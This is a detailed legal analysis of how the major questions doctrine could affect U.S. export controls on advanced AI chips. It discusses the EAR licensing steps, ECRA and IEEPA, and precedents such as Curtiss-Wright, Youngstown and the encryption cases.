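# U.S. chip export controls and the major questions doctrine: how statutory wording and military links affect their legal risk

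## Export controls, delegated power and the major questions doctrine

An export control forbids people to send an item, software or technology abroad, or to give it to a foreign person, without the government's permission. The United States controls exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are dual-use because the same chip can train artificial intelligence for a search engine or for an army. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes semiconductors as "fundamental to most industrial and national security activities".

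The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, wrote the chip rules using powers that Congress had delegated to the President in general terms. This exposes the rules, at least in principle, to the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive branch to show that Congress clearly granted any power it claims of vast economic and political significance. How exposed a given control is depends a good deal on the statute's wording and on how close the control comes to military matters.

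### One chip, from designer to buyer

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai wants to buy H200s, AI chips that the American company Nvidia designs and a contractor makes in Taiwan. Nvidia's lawyers would start with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. One part of the EAR, *Steps for Using the EAR*, is a guide to the rest. It lists five facts that determine how the rules apply: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do (such as financing a weapons project).

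Lawyers must first determine whether the EAR cover the chip. The regulations apply to nearly everything of U.S. origin and to some goods that never enter the United States. These are foreign products with more than a small share of controlled U.S. content and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods that foreign factories make with U.S. technology, software or equipment. Shipping an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore does not by itself remove the sale from BIS's jurisdiction.

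BIS classifies items using the numbered entries of its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which BIS revisited in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Whether a chip falls under this entry depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. An item that matches no entry is classified as EAR99, a catch-all category, and can usually be exported without a license.

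Whether a classification triggers a license requirement depends on the destination. For most entries, the exporter looks up the country on a chart, where an X in the relevant column means the sale needs a license unless an exception applies. A few entries list the destinations directly. An H200 bound for China needs a license. China is in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo.

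The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts exports based on the buyer or the intended use, even when the chip and destination country would not otherwise require a license. End-user controls cover companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license, and military or military-intelligence bodies in certain countries. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item, such as building a missile or running certain supercomputers. Unless BIS specifies otherwise, these restrictions cover every item subject to the EAR, including those in the least-controlled category, EAR99. A chip far too weak to fall under entry 3A090 can therefore still need a license if the Shanghai buyer is on the Entity List.

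BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that specified transactions now need a license, even if the general rules did not previously require one. Under several of the end-use provisions, including the military ones, such a notice stops even shipments already in transit. Nvidia had developed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market after earlier controls cut off its stronger ones. On April 9, 2025, the government informed Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, needed a license for China and the other D:5 countries. According to the company statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance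 Flash* concluded that BIS had apparently acted through "is informed" letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

Each license requirement comes with a policy for reviewing applications, which often matters more than the requirement because it affects whether exporters can get a license. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. It then moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The H200 is within both limits, so BIS eased the review policy for a whole product line without a new vote in Congress.

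### Whose power it is

The permanent statute for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It gives the President authority over dual-use exports, which BIS exercises through the EAR. The act is meant to restrict exports of goods that would add significantly to another country's military strength, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). It covers exports from the United States, reexports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, whether by American or foreign persons.

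The other statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Under it, the President may regulate a wide range of economic transactions with foreign persons after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents act under IEEPA by executive order and usually leave the administration to the Treasury, though the Commerce Department has also run export controls under it. Many U.S. sanctions rest on IEEPA. Meyer and Sitaraman's *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* (2023), a law review article, gives the example of the import bans on Russian products after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. IEEPA's wording is broad, but the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs.

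Both statutes delegate congressional power to the President. Article I gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and to lay taxes and duties. Article II makes the President commander in chief and gives the office a leading part in diplomacy, but it contains no power over commerce. A President can move a fleet or open talks with Beijing under Article II. Banning a private company from selling a civilian product to a private customer abroad regulates foreign commerce, so the President normally needs authority from a statute. If the statute does not cover the ban, the government must rely on the President's own constitutional powers, which are weakest when the goods, the buyer and the use are all civilian.

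### How the major questions doctrine developed

Congress often delegates power in broad language, and courts usually read that language to decide what it covers. Over several decades, though, the Supreme Court came to treat some agencies' claims of power with more suspicion. In 1994 it ruled that the Federal Communications Commission's power to "modify" rate rules did not let it abolish them for much of the telephone industry. In 2000 it ruled that the Food and Drug Administration's authority over "drugs" and "devices" did not cover cigarettes. In 2021 it stopped a public health agency from halting evictions nationwide under a power to prevent the spread of disease, and in January 2022 it blocked a workplace safety agency's vaccine-or-test mandate for 84 million workers. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court’s “Major Questions” Doctrine* (2022) noted that, as of May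 2022, no majority opinion had used the phrase "major questions doctrine".

The Supreme Court adopted the name "major questions doctrine" six weeks later, in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction" that had been shown to work. For four decades, EPA had taken "system" to mean something a plant could install or do to run more cleanly. In 2015, it decided that the word also covered shifting electricity production across the grid, from coal to gas and from both to wind and solar. It projected that coal's share of production would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030, and set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without shifting production in this way.

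Six justices held that Congress had not given EPA that power. Chief Justice John Roberts conceded that shifting generation could fit the dictionary definition of a "system", but he wrote that almost anything could, and that the word on its own was "an empty vessel". In extraordinary cases, he wrote, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization", which is more than "a merely plausible textual basis".

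A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the Secretary of Education's plan to cancel about $430 billion owed by 43 million student loan borrowers. The Secretary had relied on the HEROES Act, a statute from the early 2000s that let him "waive or modify" student loan rules in a national emergency. The majority first read the statute in the ordinary way and found that "modify" means a modest change, which the cancellation was not. It then added the major questions doctrine as a second, independent ground. The Court also rejected two government arguments that matter for export controls. The government had argued that Congress leaves emergency powers vague on purpose so that officials can respond to unforeseen events, and that the doctrine applies only when the government imposes burdens, not when it provides benefits.

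Lawyers treat four recurring circumstances in these decisions as triggers for the doctrine. The most obvious is economic and political significance. The Court has never set a threshold, but it found tens of billions of dollars sufficient in the eviction case and noted that the loan program was ten times larger. The second is novelty. EPA had used the provision only a handful of times since 1970, and past waivers under the HEROES Act had been small and technical. The third is a poor fit between the action and the text, especially where the text is old or a minor provision of the statute. The fourth is that Congress has considered a measure and not enacted it. Congress had repeatedly rejected emissions-trading schemes like EPA's, and it had considered more than 80 student loan bills in the two years before 2021.

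Some justices add that an agency should stay within its expertise, so a health agency's claim to regulate landlords is open to doubt. But working in its own field does not guarantee that an agency will win, since the Department of Education lost its case about student loans. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in that case that the doctrine is not an "on-off switch" and that each further sign makes it less likely that Congress granted the power without saying so.

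This leaves a lot of room for argument at the first step. In his 2022 paper *West Virginia v. EPA*, the law professor Jonathan Adler complained that Roberts had paid too little attention to the statute and had first asked whether the question was major, while giving lower courts little guidance on how to decide that.

If a court decides that a question is major, the government can still win by showing that Congress clearly authorized the action. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in the EPA case, said he would consider where the provision sits in the statute as a whole, how old it is and what problem Congress had in mind, how the executive has read it over the years, and whether the action suits the agency's mission. Several of these factors also help decide whether a question is major, so the same facts tend to matter at both steps. A novel use of a statute makes the question look major and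 the authorization look unclear, while a long, steady practice helps the government on both. Clear text can also settle the matter quickly. In at least one earlier case, over greenhouse gases from motor vehicles, the Court rejected the major questions argument because the plain language of the Clean Air Act covered those gases.

The justices disagree about how far the doctrine departs from ordinary statutory interpretation, in which courts look for the best reading of the words. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, so the government can have the better reading and still lose if the statute is not clear enough. Barrett sees it as common sense about context, so a government with the best reading wins. She compares a delegation to a parent handing a babysitter a credit card and saying "make sure the kids have fun". The words literally allow two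 days at an out-of-town amusement park, but nobody would take them as permission for that without further context, such as tickets left on the counter or earlier trips of the same kind. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought the majority had invented a demand for specificity that defeats the purpose of broad delegations, which is to let officials deal with events that Congress could not predict.

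The choice between Gorsuch's and Barrett's approaches could well decide a challenge to an export control. Under Barrett's approach, long-standing practice counts in the government's favor when the statutory text is broad, even if Congress never spelled out the particular step.

The nondelegation doctrine, which constitutionally limits how much lawmaking power Congress may give away at all, is a separate objection, though the two often appear in the same brief. A major questions challenger argues that Congress did not grant the power. If that argument succeeds, the court blocks the agency's action but leaves the statute in place, and Congress can pass a clearer one. Clearer wording would not resolve a nondelegation challenge, which argues that Congress could not grant the power on such terms. In practice, courts have asked only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the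 executive, a test that Barrett says largely leaves Congress to police itself. But a very broad statute can face both objections. In the vaccine case, Gorsuch argued that Congress had not clearly authorized the mandate, and that if it had, the grant would probably have been unconstitutional because it had no real limit.

### Statutory specificity and military adjacency

Two variables matter most in comparing export controls under this law. The first, statutory specificity, is how closely the words of a statute match the action that the executive takes under it. A statute can match an action closely without being detailed. For example, a law that lets an official "close roads" is broad, but it clearly covers closing a particular road. The match is poor if the official uses the law to shut the shops along the road, on the theory that shoppers cause traffic, and listing more roads in the statute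 would not improve it.

Military adjacency is how close the controlled item, its user or its use is to armed forces, weapons or military intelligence. It is high for a missile guidance chip and low for a graphics card in a teenager's computer. An export can be close to the military in one of these respects but not in another. For example, an army laboratory could buy the same graphics card.

Military links may affect how a court reads what Congress meant for two reasons. Barrett's babysitter example suggests the first. She wrote that we would think differently about the same trip if a parent had left the children with the other parent, because parents share authority over their children. She was explaining why Congress is in charge of domestic policy and did not discuss the armed forces, but her reasoning carries over fairly naturally. Where the President has constitutional powers of his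 own, a loosely worded grant from Congress is less surprising, and a court has less reason to demand precision. The second, plainer reason is that ECRA itself refers to the military potential of other countries, so evidence about military use helps to show that an action fits the text. To that extent, statutory wording and military links overlap.

Meyer and Sitaraman doubt that courts can use the foreign or military character of a case to decide whether the major questions doctrine applies. They argue that governments now use economic measures for many purposes they once pursued with armies, and that these measures also reshape business at home. In their view, if judges exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine, Presidents would run domestic policy through foreign-affairs statutes, while applying it in full would lead judges to second-guess security decisions they are badly placed to make.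 This is a strong objection to a flat exemption, but a weaker one to treating a measure's military connection as a matter of degree. Even then, a judge would have to decide how closely a general-purpose chip is tied to military use.

A control can easily have specific statutory wording but weak military links, or the reverse, because the wording comes from Congress, while military links draw much of their legal weight from the President's own powers. If a President used a vaguely worded emergency law to stop a shipment of radios to an enemy army, the statute would offer little support, but the President's Article II powers would be directly relevant. If a statute instead named a consumer product and a country and told the Commerce Department to license every sale for reasons unrelated to defense, the government would have little need of Article II, because Congress had given clear instructions.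 Harder cases have some of each, and the power plant and student loan cases, both about domestic programs, did not settle how much of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

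## The arms embargo of 1934 and the steel seizure of 1952

Two older Supreme Court cases help show how far a military connection can support presidential action. In 1936 the Court upheld an arms embargo that Congress had expressly authorized. In 1952 it stopped President Harry Truman from taking over most of the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even though American troops fighting in Korea needed steel for their weapons.

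### Fifteen machine guns for Bolivia

Bolivia and Paraguay went to war in 1932 over the Chaco, a region both claimed. On May 28, 1934, Congress passed a joint resolution, which has the force of a statute, that let President Franklin Roosevelt ban American arms sales to the two countries by proclamation. He first had to find that a ban might help restore peace, consult other American republics, and have their cooperation. He could make exceptions, and he could lift the ban when he liked. Violators faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Roosevelt issued the proclamation the same day.

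In the prosecution that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp* (1936), the government charged the company and several others with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia, starting the day after the proclamation. The 1934 resolution banned sales within the United States to the warring countries and did not mention shipping, but it worked as an export control because Bolivia was buying the guns to use in the Chaco. Its wording also closely followed a 1912 resolution that let the President ban arms exports to countries in the Americas that were in turmoil.

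The defendants did not dispute that machine guns were arms or that the resolution covered Bolivia. Their best argument was that Congress had given its lawmaking power to the president. Roosevelt alone decided whether a ban would help and when it began and ended, and the resolution set no standard for the exceptions he could make. The argument was serious at the time because in 1935 the Court had twice struck down parts of a single New Deal law for delegating too much power over the domestic economy. The trial court accepted the argument.

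The Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting. Justice George Sutherland assumed, without deciding, that such a loose grant of power would be invalid in domestic affairs. He upheld this one because its whole aim was to affect a war abroad, and in foreign affairs the President negotiates, has confidential information and may need to change course. He also relied on long practice. In 1794 Congress let the President embargo ships in American ports whenever he thought public safety required it, and later Congresses passed many similar laws.

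The defendants also complained that Roosevelt had not said whether any American republic was among the governments that cooperated. Sutherland rejected this objection because Roosevelt's finding followed the resolution's wording. This part of the ruling helps any administration defending an export control, since it suggests courts will not demand much detail behind a President's findings.

Sutherland also went much further, writing that power over foreign affairs had passed directly from the British Crown to the Union and so did not depend on the Constitution's grants. He called the President the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, with a "plenary and exclusive" power that requires no act of Congress. The case did not require any of these claims, because Congress had passed an act and Roosevelt had followed it. Justice Robert Jackson described much of the 1936 opinion as dictum,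 meaning remarks that do not decide the case or bind later courts, in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court also refused to read the opinion as support for a broad presidential power over foreign relations.

A major questions objection to the embargo would almost certainly have failed, because Congress had named the goods and the conflict and described the exact step that Roosevelt took. He had wide discretion over whether and when to act, but very little over what to ban. *Curtiss-Wright* is therefore much better authority against a nondelegation challenge than against a major questions challenge. A government lawyer defending a chip rule can cite it to show that Congress may give the President wide discretion over exports, but it does not help show that Congress gave him discretion over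 the particular export the rule restricts.

### Steel for the Korean War

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers failed to agree on a new contract, and the union called a national strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was to begin, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. He said in the order that nearly all weapons contained steel, that the atomic energy program needed it too, and that a stoppage would put soldiers in the field in more danger.

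The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes let the President take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them, and it called the procedure in one "much too cumbersome". Its best argument was that the President's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief, taken together, must let him prevent a disaster in wartime. The companies could reply that in 1947, while debating the Taft-Hartley Act, a law on labor disputes, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures. The act instead let Truman order the strikers back to work for eighty days, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

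Truman lost six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Earlier cases had given military commanders broad powers in a theater of war, but Black would not extend them to the seizure of private mills at home. He wrote that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

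Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, so even supplying the armed forces is mainly its responsibility. He wrote that the commander in chief of the army and navy is not also commander in chief "of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". He was particularly worried that a President could send troops abroad on his own authority and then use their needs to justify taking control of the economy at home.

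The steel seizure case weakens the argument that the military importance of chips gives the President power over them. Steel was at least as important to weapons in 1952, the country was fighting the Korean War, and the President still lost. But Truman intervened in a domestic labor dispute, whereas an export control is meant to affect what a foreign country can get. Justice Jackson wrote that he would give the President the widest latitude in commanding the nation's forces "when turned against the outside world". A government lawyer would quote that line, and a challenger would answer that Jackson was writing about commanding armed forces, which do not include a private company's chips.

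### Jackson's three categories

Jackson argued that a President's power depends on what Congress has done, and he sorted cases into three rough groups.

The President's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, expressly or by implication, because he can then add his own powers to everything Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges such an action has a heavy burden. The 1934 embargo falls into this category, as does Roosevelt's 1940 transfer of old destroyers to Britain in exchange for air bases. Congress had allowed the disposal of such ships if the government certified that they were not essential to American defense.

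When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the President can rely only on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". An export ban would fall there if every export statute had expired, Congress had not responded, and the President stopped a shipment of radar parts to a country whose air force was attacking American planes. Jackson thought that in such cases congressional inaction might sometimes enable the President to act, and that the result would probably depend more on events than on legal theory.

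The President is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1940 Roosevelt also wanted to give Britain small patrol boats, or "mosquito boats". His lawyers advised him that Congress had prohibited their release, and he did not send them. If he had, he could have won in court only by showing that Congress had no authority over the matter. A President would be in the same position if Congress ordered the Commerce Department to let a certain chip be sold freely and he blocked the sales anyway. Jackson counted the steel seizure among actions against the will of Congress because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the kind of problem it was meant to solve.

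The major questions doctrine can move a case from one group to another. A President who relies on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) claims that Congress authorized the control. If a court finds the statute's wording too vague to authorize such a large step, he loses that claim and must argue that Congress was merely silent. If Congress had also voted down the same control, a challenger would compare the case to the steel seizure.

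### Weapons and dual-use items

The main law governing weapons exports is now the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. It lets the President control trade in "defense articles" and "defense services" and decide which items belong on the United States Munitions List. The State Department administers the system, and the act bars courts from reviewing a decision to put an item on the list.

The act gives little detail and lets the President choose which items to control, much as Congress had let Roosevelt judge whether an embargo would help restore peace. But the act is about weapons, and when the State Department requires a license for a missile's guidance system, it is doing what the act describes to an item designed for military use. The wording and the military connection both favor the government, so a major questions challenge seems unlikely to succeed.

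Controls on dual-use items are more open to legal challenge because ECRA lets the executive branch decide which ordinary products would help a foreign army enough to justify restricting them. The government's best argument is that Congress knew it was covering civilian goods, since that is the purpose of a law on dual-use exports. The challenger's best argument is that armies use trucks, medicines and office software, so if some military value is enough to justify a restriction, the President could restrict a large part of American trade on his own judgment.

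Even a military statute can be a poor fit for what a President does under it. If a President put ordinary laptops on the Munitions List, he would be calling a consumer product a defense article. The statute's wording would fit that decision badly, but the bar on judicial review would make it difficult to challenge.

### Three shipments without a statute

A hypothetical case with no applicable statute can help show how much the military connection adds. Suppose a court held that no statute covered three shipments to a rival country, and Congress had said nothing else about them. The first is a guidance part for a missile, the second an AI chip for an army laboratory, and the third an identical chip for a computer shop.

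The President's case would be strongest for the missile part. He could argue that he was protecting American forces from a weapon that might be aimed at them, which is close to a commander in chief's ordinary work. Sutherland's remarks about foreign affairs would help a little. But Presidents have usually asked Congress for this kind of power, and Roosevelt had a statute even for machine guns going to a war zone. Neither the 1936 case nor the 1952 case decided whether a President may stop a private arms sale on his own authority, and there is very little precedent on the limits of his Article II powers.

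The laboratory's chip has a military connection because of its buyer. The President could still make a plausible argument if he had good evidence about the laboratory's work. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, sees a possible link to the commander in chief's role where chips directly enable weapons or military communications. But this argument would support stopping one sale to one laboratory, not a rule for every chip of that speed, since most of those chips will never have a military use.

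The President would have almost nothing to rely on to block a sale to the computer shop. Del Terzo believes the President has no inherent authority to stop a private company from selling its products abroad. The government could argue that the shop might resell the chip to the army, and it made similar military findings when it wrote the chip rules. But without a statute that refers to military potential, these findings closely resemble Truman's argument about steel, since almost any useful product might help an army.

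Only Congress can create federal crimes, so without a statute the President could not prosecute the exporter, even over the missile part. The penalties in *Curtiss-Wright* came from the joint resolution. Jackson also denied that a President could seize property without legal authority just because the military needed it. The exporter could therefore challenge an order to hold the part at the port, and would not risk prison by ignoring it.

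The answers could matter even while the statutes remain in force. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Donald Trump's emergency tariffs, Justice Neil Gorsuch tied the strength of the major questions doctrine to whether the President has independent power over the subject. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs at all. Under Gorsuch's approach, a court would demand the clearest statutory wording for a control on the chip going to the shop.

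### Would courts read a security statute narrowly?

Scholars disagree about how the doctrine will affect economic measures against foreign countries. Meyer and Sitaraman argue in *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* that it could disable many of them. The statutes authorizing these measures are broad, and the measures can have larger domestic effects than policies the Court has already struck down. For example, the United States imported about $13 billion of Russian oil and gasoline in 2021, and restrictions on Russian imports after the invasion of Ukraine contributed to record gasoline prices. If a court treated such a measure as a major question, the general wording of the emergency statute might not be enough to authorize it.

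Meyer and Sitaraman think the threat of litigation would do damage even if the government usually won. Agency lawyers might advise against lawful measures because they could not predict how a court would rule, and a foreign government might wait for a court to lift the sanctions instead of changing its behavior. They also suggest that a President who could not use sanctions might turn to drone strikes or limited air strikes.

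In a 2025 student note, *Foreign Affairs Exceptionalism in Statutory Interpretation*, Ezra reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the Supreme Court already applies a "reverse major questions doctrine" in security cases. When the President has a credible constitutional claim and the statute is ambiguous, the Court tends to choose the reading that gives him more power. Ezra thinks the justices do this because they would rather say that Congress authorized an action than define the limits of Article II, a ruling that could bind the country for generations.

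The clearest example is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the President had suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the agreement that freed the American hostages there. The Court found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not authorize the suspension, but upheld it anyway based on the "general tenor" of other legislation and Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements, which is far from requiring clear authorization. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld limits on entry by nationals of several countries under a broadly worded immigration law. A lower court had used an early major questions case to rule against the President, but the justices did not mention that argument.

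The two older cases are poor tests of Ezra's theory. The 1934 resolution plainly covered the guns, so the Court did not have to read it generously, and in the steel case the government did not rely on a statute at all. The passport cases are better tests, and their results are mixed. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) the Court ruled that the State Department had no authority to deny an American a passport for his communist beliefs. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) it upheld a restriction on travel to Cuba, and it distinguished *Kent* partly because the government had not shown a consistent enough practice in that case. So the Court does not always choose the broader reading of a statute, and past practice can decide which reading it chooses.

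The tariff ruling is a bigger problem for Ezra, who had listed tariffs with a security purpose among the subjects on which the Court was likely to read a statute broadly. The Court read IEEPA narrowly instead. But the government had conceded that the President has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the justices had no difficult Article II question to avoid. A narrower version of the theory therefore survives, in which courts may read a statute broadly when they would otherwise have to decide whether the President has inherent power to act. That could help the government with the missile part and perhaps with the army laboratory, but probably not with the computer shop.

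The ruling also gives Meyer and Sitaraman some support, since the tariffs were struck down despite their connection to foreign affairs. It is weaker evidence that courts would strike down an export ban, because tariffs are taxes and three of the six justices in the majority relied on ordinary interpretation rather than the major questions doctrine. The 1936 case also suggests that the doctrine poses little risk when a statute describes the measure the President takes.

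Much then depends on how precisely a court expects Congress to have described the measure. Meyer and Sitaraman illustrate this with limits on Chinese investment. Congress has not expressly authorized a general system of advance restrictions, but it has clearly authorized the President to restrict investments that threaten national security. Similarly, ECRA does not mention a license requirement for AI chips above a certain speed, but it authorizes controls on dual-use exports that would add significantly to another country's military strength. A court that considers this authorization specific enough will probably uphold a chip control backed by good evidence of military use, even if many of the buyers are civilians.

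## Export controls under emergency powers, and the 2018 act that replaced them

Before 2018, Congress never passed a permanent statute for dual-use export controls. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001, for periods ranging from weeks to years. Each time, the President declared an emergency under IEEPA and told the Commerce Department to keep enforcing the same regulations.

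During the last and longest gap, the EAR depended on emergency powers for 17 years. President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13222 on August 17, 2001, three days before the act expired, according to *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025), a law student's comment on BIS's powers.

IEEPA was an awkward basis for permanent rules. Under the U.S. Code, a President may use it only to deal with the threat behind his emergency declaration, and not "for any other purpose". Bush identified the threat as foreign parties' unrestricted access to American goods and technology. A challenger's best argument was that this danger exists whenever the country has no export law, and that it had none in 2001 because Congress had not renewed the old one. The government's best answer was that Congress knew about the arrangement, kept funding the agency that ran it, and could have ended it by passing a new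 statute.

### How courts treated the gaps

Courts mostly accepted the arrangement. They had dealt with an earlier gap that began in 1976, when a previous export act expired and President Gerald Ford kept the regulations in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act, IEEPA's predecessor. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld convictions for sending laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during that gap. The judges would not decide whether a real emergency existed, which they considered a political question, but they did rule that the regulations fell within the power Congress had delegated.

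In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the confidentiality clause of the expired 1979 act still protected license applications from public disclosure. But in 2010 the same court ruled that it could not hear a Macedonian company's appeal of a penalty for violating the export rules. The clause allowing such appeals had expired with the act, and the judges held that a President cannot give a court jurisdiction by executive order.

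These courts did not apply the major questions doctrine. If they had, the government would still have had a good case, because the text of IEEPA fits export controls much better than tariffs. Title 50, § 1702 of the U.S. Code lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the "exportation" of property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. The regulations' connection to the military was less consistent, since they covered ordinary computers as well as parts for nuclear plants. A judge who shared Justice Gorsuch's view of the doctrine might also have objected to an emergency that lasted 17 years.

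### The encryption cases

The most serious challenge to the use of IEEPA came from people who wanted to publish encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The State Department had long controlled such software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written one such program, sued the department. In late 1996, shortly before the trial judge ruled on those weapons controls, President Bill Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary encryption products to the Commerce Department, as the judge recounted in her next opinion, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997).

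The transfer gave challengers a new argument about statutory authority. The 1979 act had lapsed again, so the Commerce Department was relying on IEEPA, which does not let the President restrict exports of "any information or informational materials". That exception plausibly covers source code, the text that programmers write.

The Justice Department replied that courts could not review the President's decision to keep the regulations in force under IEEPA, and that the statute did not protect encryption software anyway. It could cite an exception that removes the protection from exports "otherwise controlled" under certain sections of the 1979 act. The challengers could answer that those sections had expired.

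The IEEPA argument failed. In August 1997 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein, but on free-speech grounds. She found the licensing rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. She then suspended her injunction while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. An appeals panel agreed with her in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case.

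Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case in Ohio. He worried that the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his course on computers and the law, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. A federal judge ruled against him in *Junger v. Daley* (1998), partly on the grounds that source code is "inherently functional" and the rules restricted what it does, not the ideas in it. In 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, reversed the decision and sent the case back. By then the government had relaxed the rules, and no appeals court settled whether IEEPA covered encryption software.

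The cases are therefore weak authority on how far IEEPA extends. They matter little for chips, which are physical goods, and more for controls on software, chip designs and the files that make up an AI model.

### What Congress kept in 2018

Congress passed ECRA in August 2018. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. A transition clause kept in force the regulations, licenses and orders from the IEEPA years, so Congress had now approved those regulations by statute, despite any earlier doubts about them.

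ECRA also kept much of the older wording. It repeats, almost word for word, the 1979 act's language limiting controls to exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential. Courts often presume that when Congress re-enacts a phrase, it accepts the way officials have used it. That presumption helps the government most under Justice Barrett's approach, in which past practice is part of the context. The challenger would reply that Congress approved only the kinds of controls it had seen by 2018.

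Del Terzo thinks that Congress went part of the way toward clearly authorizing export controls when it replaced the emergency arrangement with the 2018 act. How far it went depends on the act's individual provisions, some of which are very broad.

### The power over items

Under the main grant of authority, *Title 50, § 4812* of the U.S. Code, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". *Section 4801* of the same title defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology".

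These words make the grant very broad. A chip is a commodity, and requiring a license to send it abroad is an ordinary way to control its export. The government does not have to stretch a vague word the way the Environmental Protection Agency stretched "system". The act also defines dual-use items, but the main grant covers items in general, so a challenger could not defeat a control just by showing that a product was mostly civilian.

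Congress widened the power further by telling the President to impose controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", so an exporter cannot avoid the controls by calling a shipment a gift, a transfer between branches of one company, or part of a joint venture.

The act's grant of authority still has limits. The definition of an item does not mention services, and the act does not specify when a foreign-made product is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The text therefore supports a control on chips exported from California more clearly than one on computing services or foreign-made goods.

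### The purposes that limit it

The act's policy statement, 50 U.S.C. § 4811, contains most of its limits. The government may use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to serve either of two broad aims.

The first is to restrict items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and harm American national security. The word "significant" narrows the grant, because a trivial military benefit is not enough. But Congress wrote "potential", so the government need not prove that an army is already using the item. It could rely on evidence that a foreign military could use an advanced chip to design weapons or analyze intelligence, even if the buyer had no such plans.

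The second aim is to restrict exports where necessary to "further significantly" American foreign policy or to meet international obligations. This greatly widens the grant of authority, since foreign policy can concern almost anything. Del Terzo argues that this ground comes close to letting the President authorize himself, and that it resembles IEEPA's open-ended delegation, which three justices found insufficient to authorize the emergency tariffs. The words "necessary" and "significantly" give a court little to apply. A government lawyer defending a chip rule would do better to rely mainly on military potential, where the statute's wording and the military evidence support each other.

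Congress then listed more specific purposes, including stopping weapons proliferation, countering "military programs that could pose a threat" to the United States or its allies, preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights. Another paragraph calls for controls to be "tailored" to core technologies and to anything else "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat". Although tailoring narrows the grant, the word "capable" widens it again because a general-purpose chip has many possible uses.

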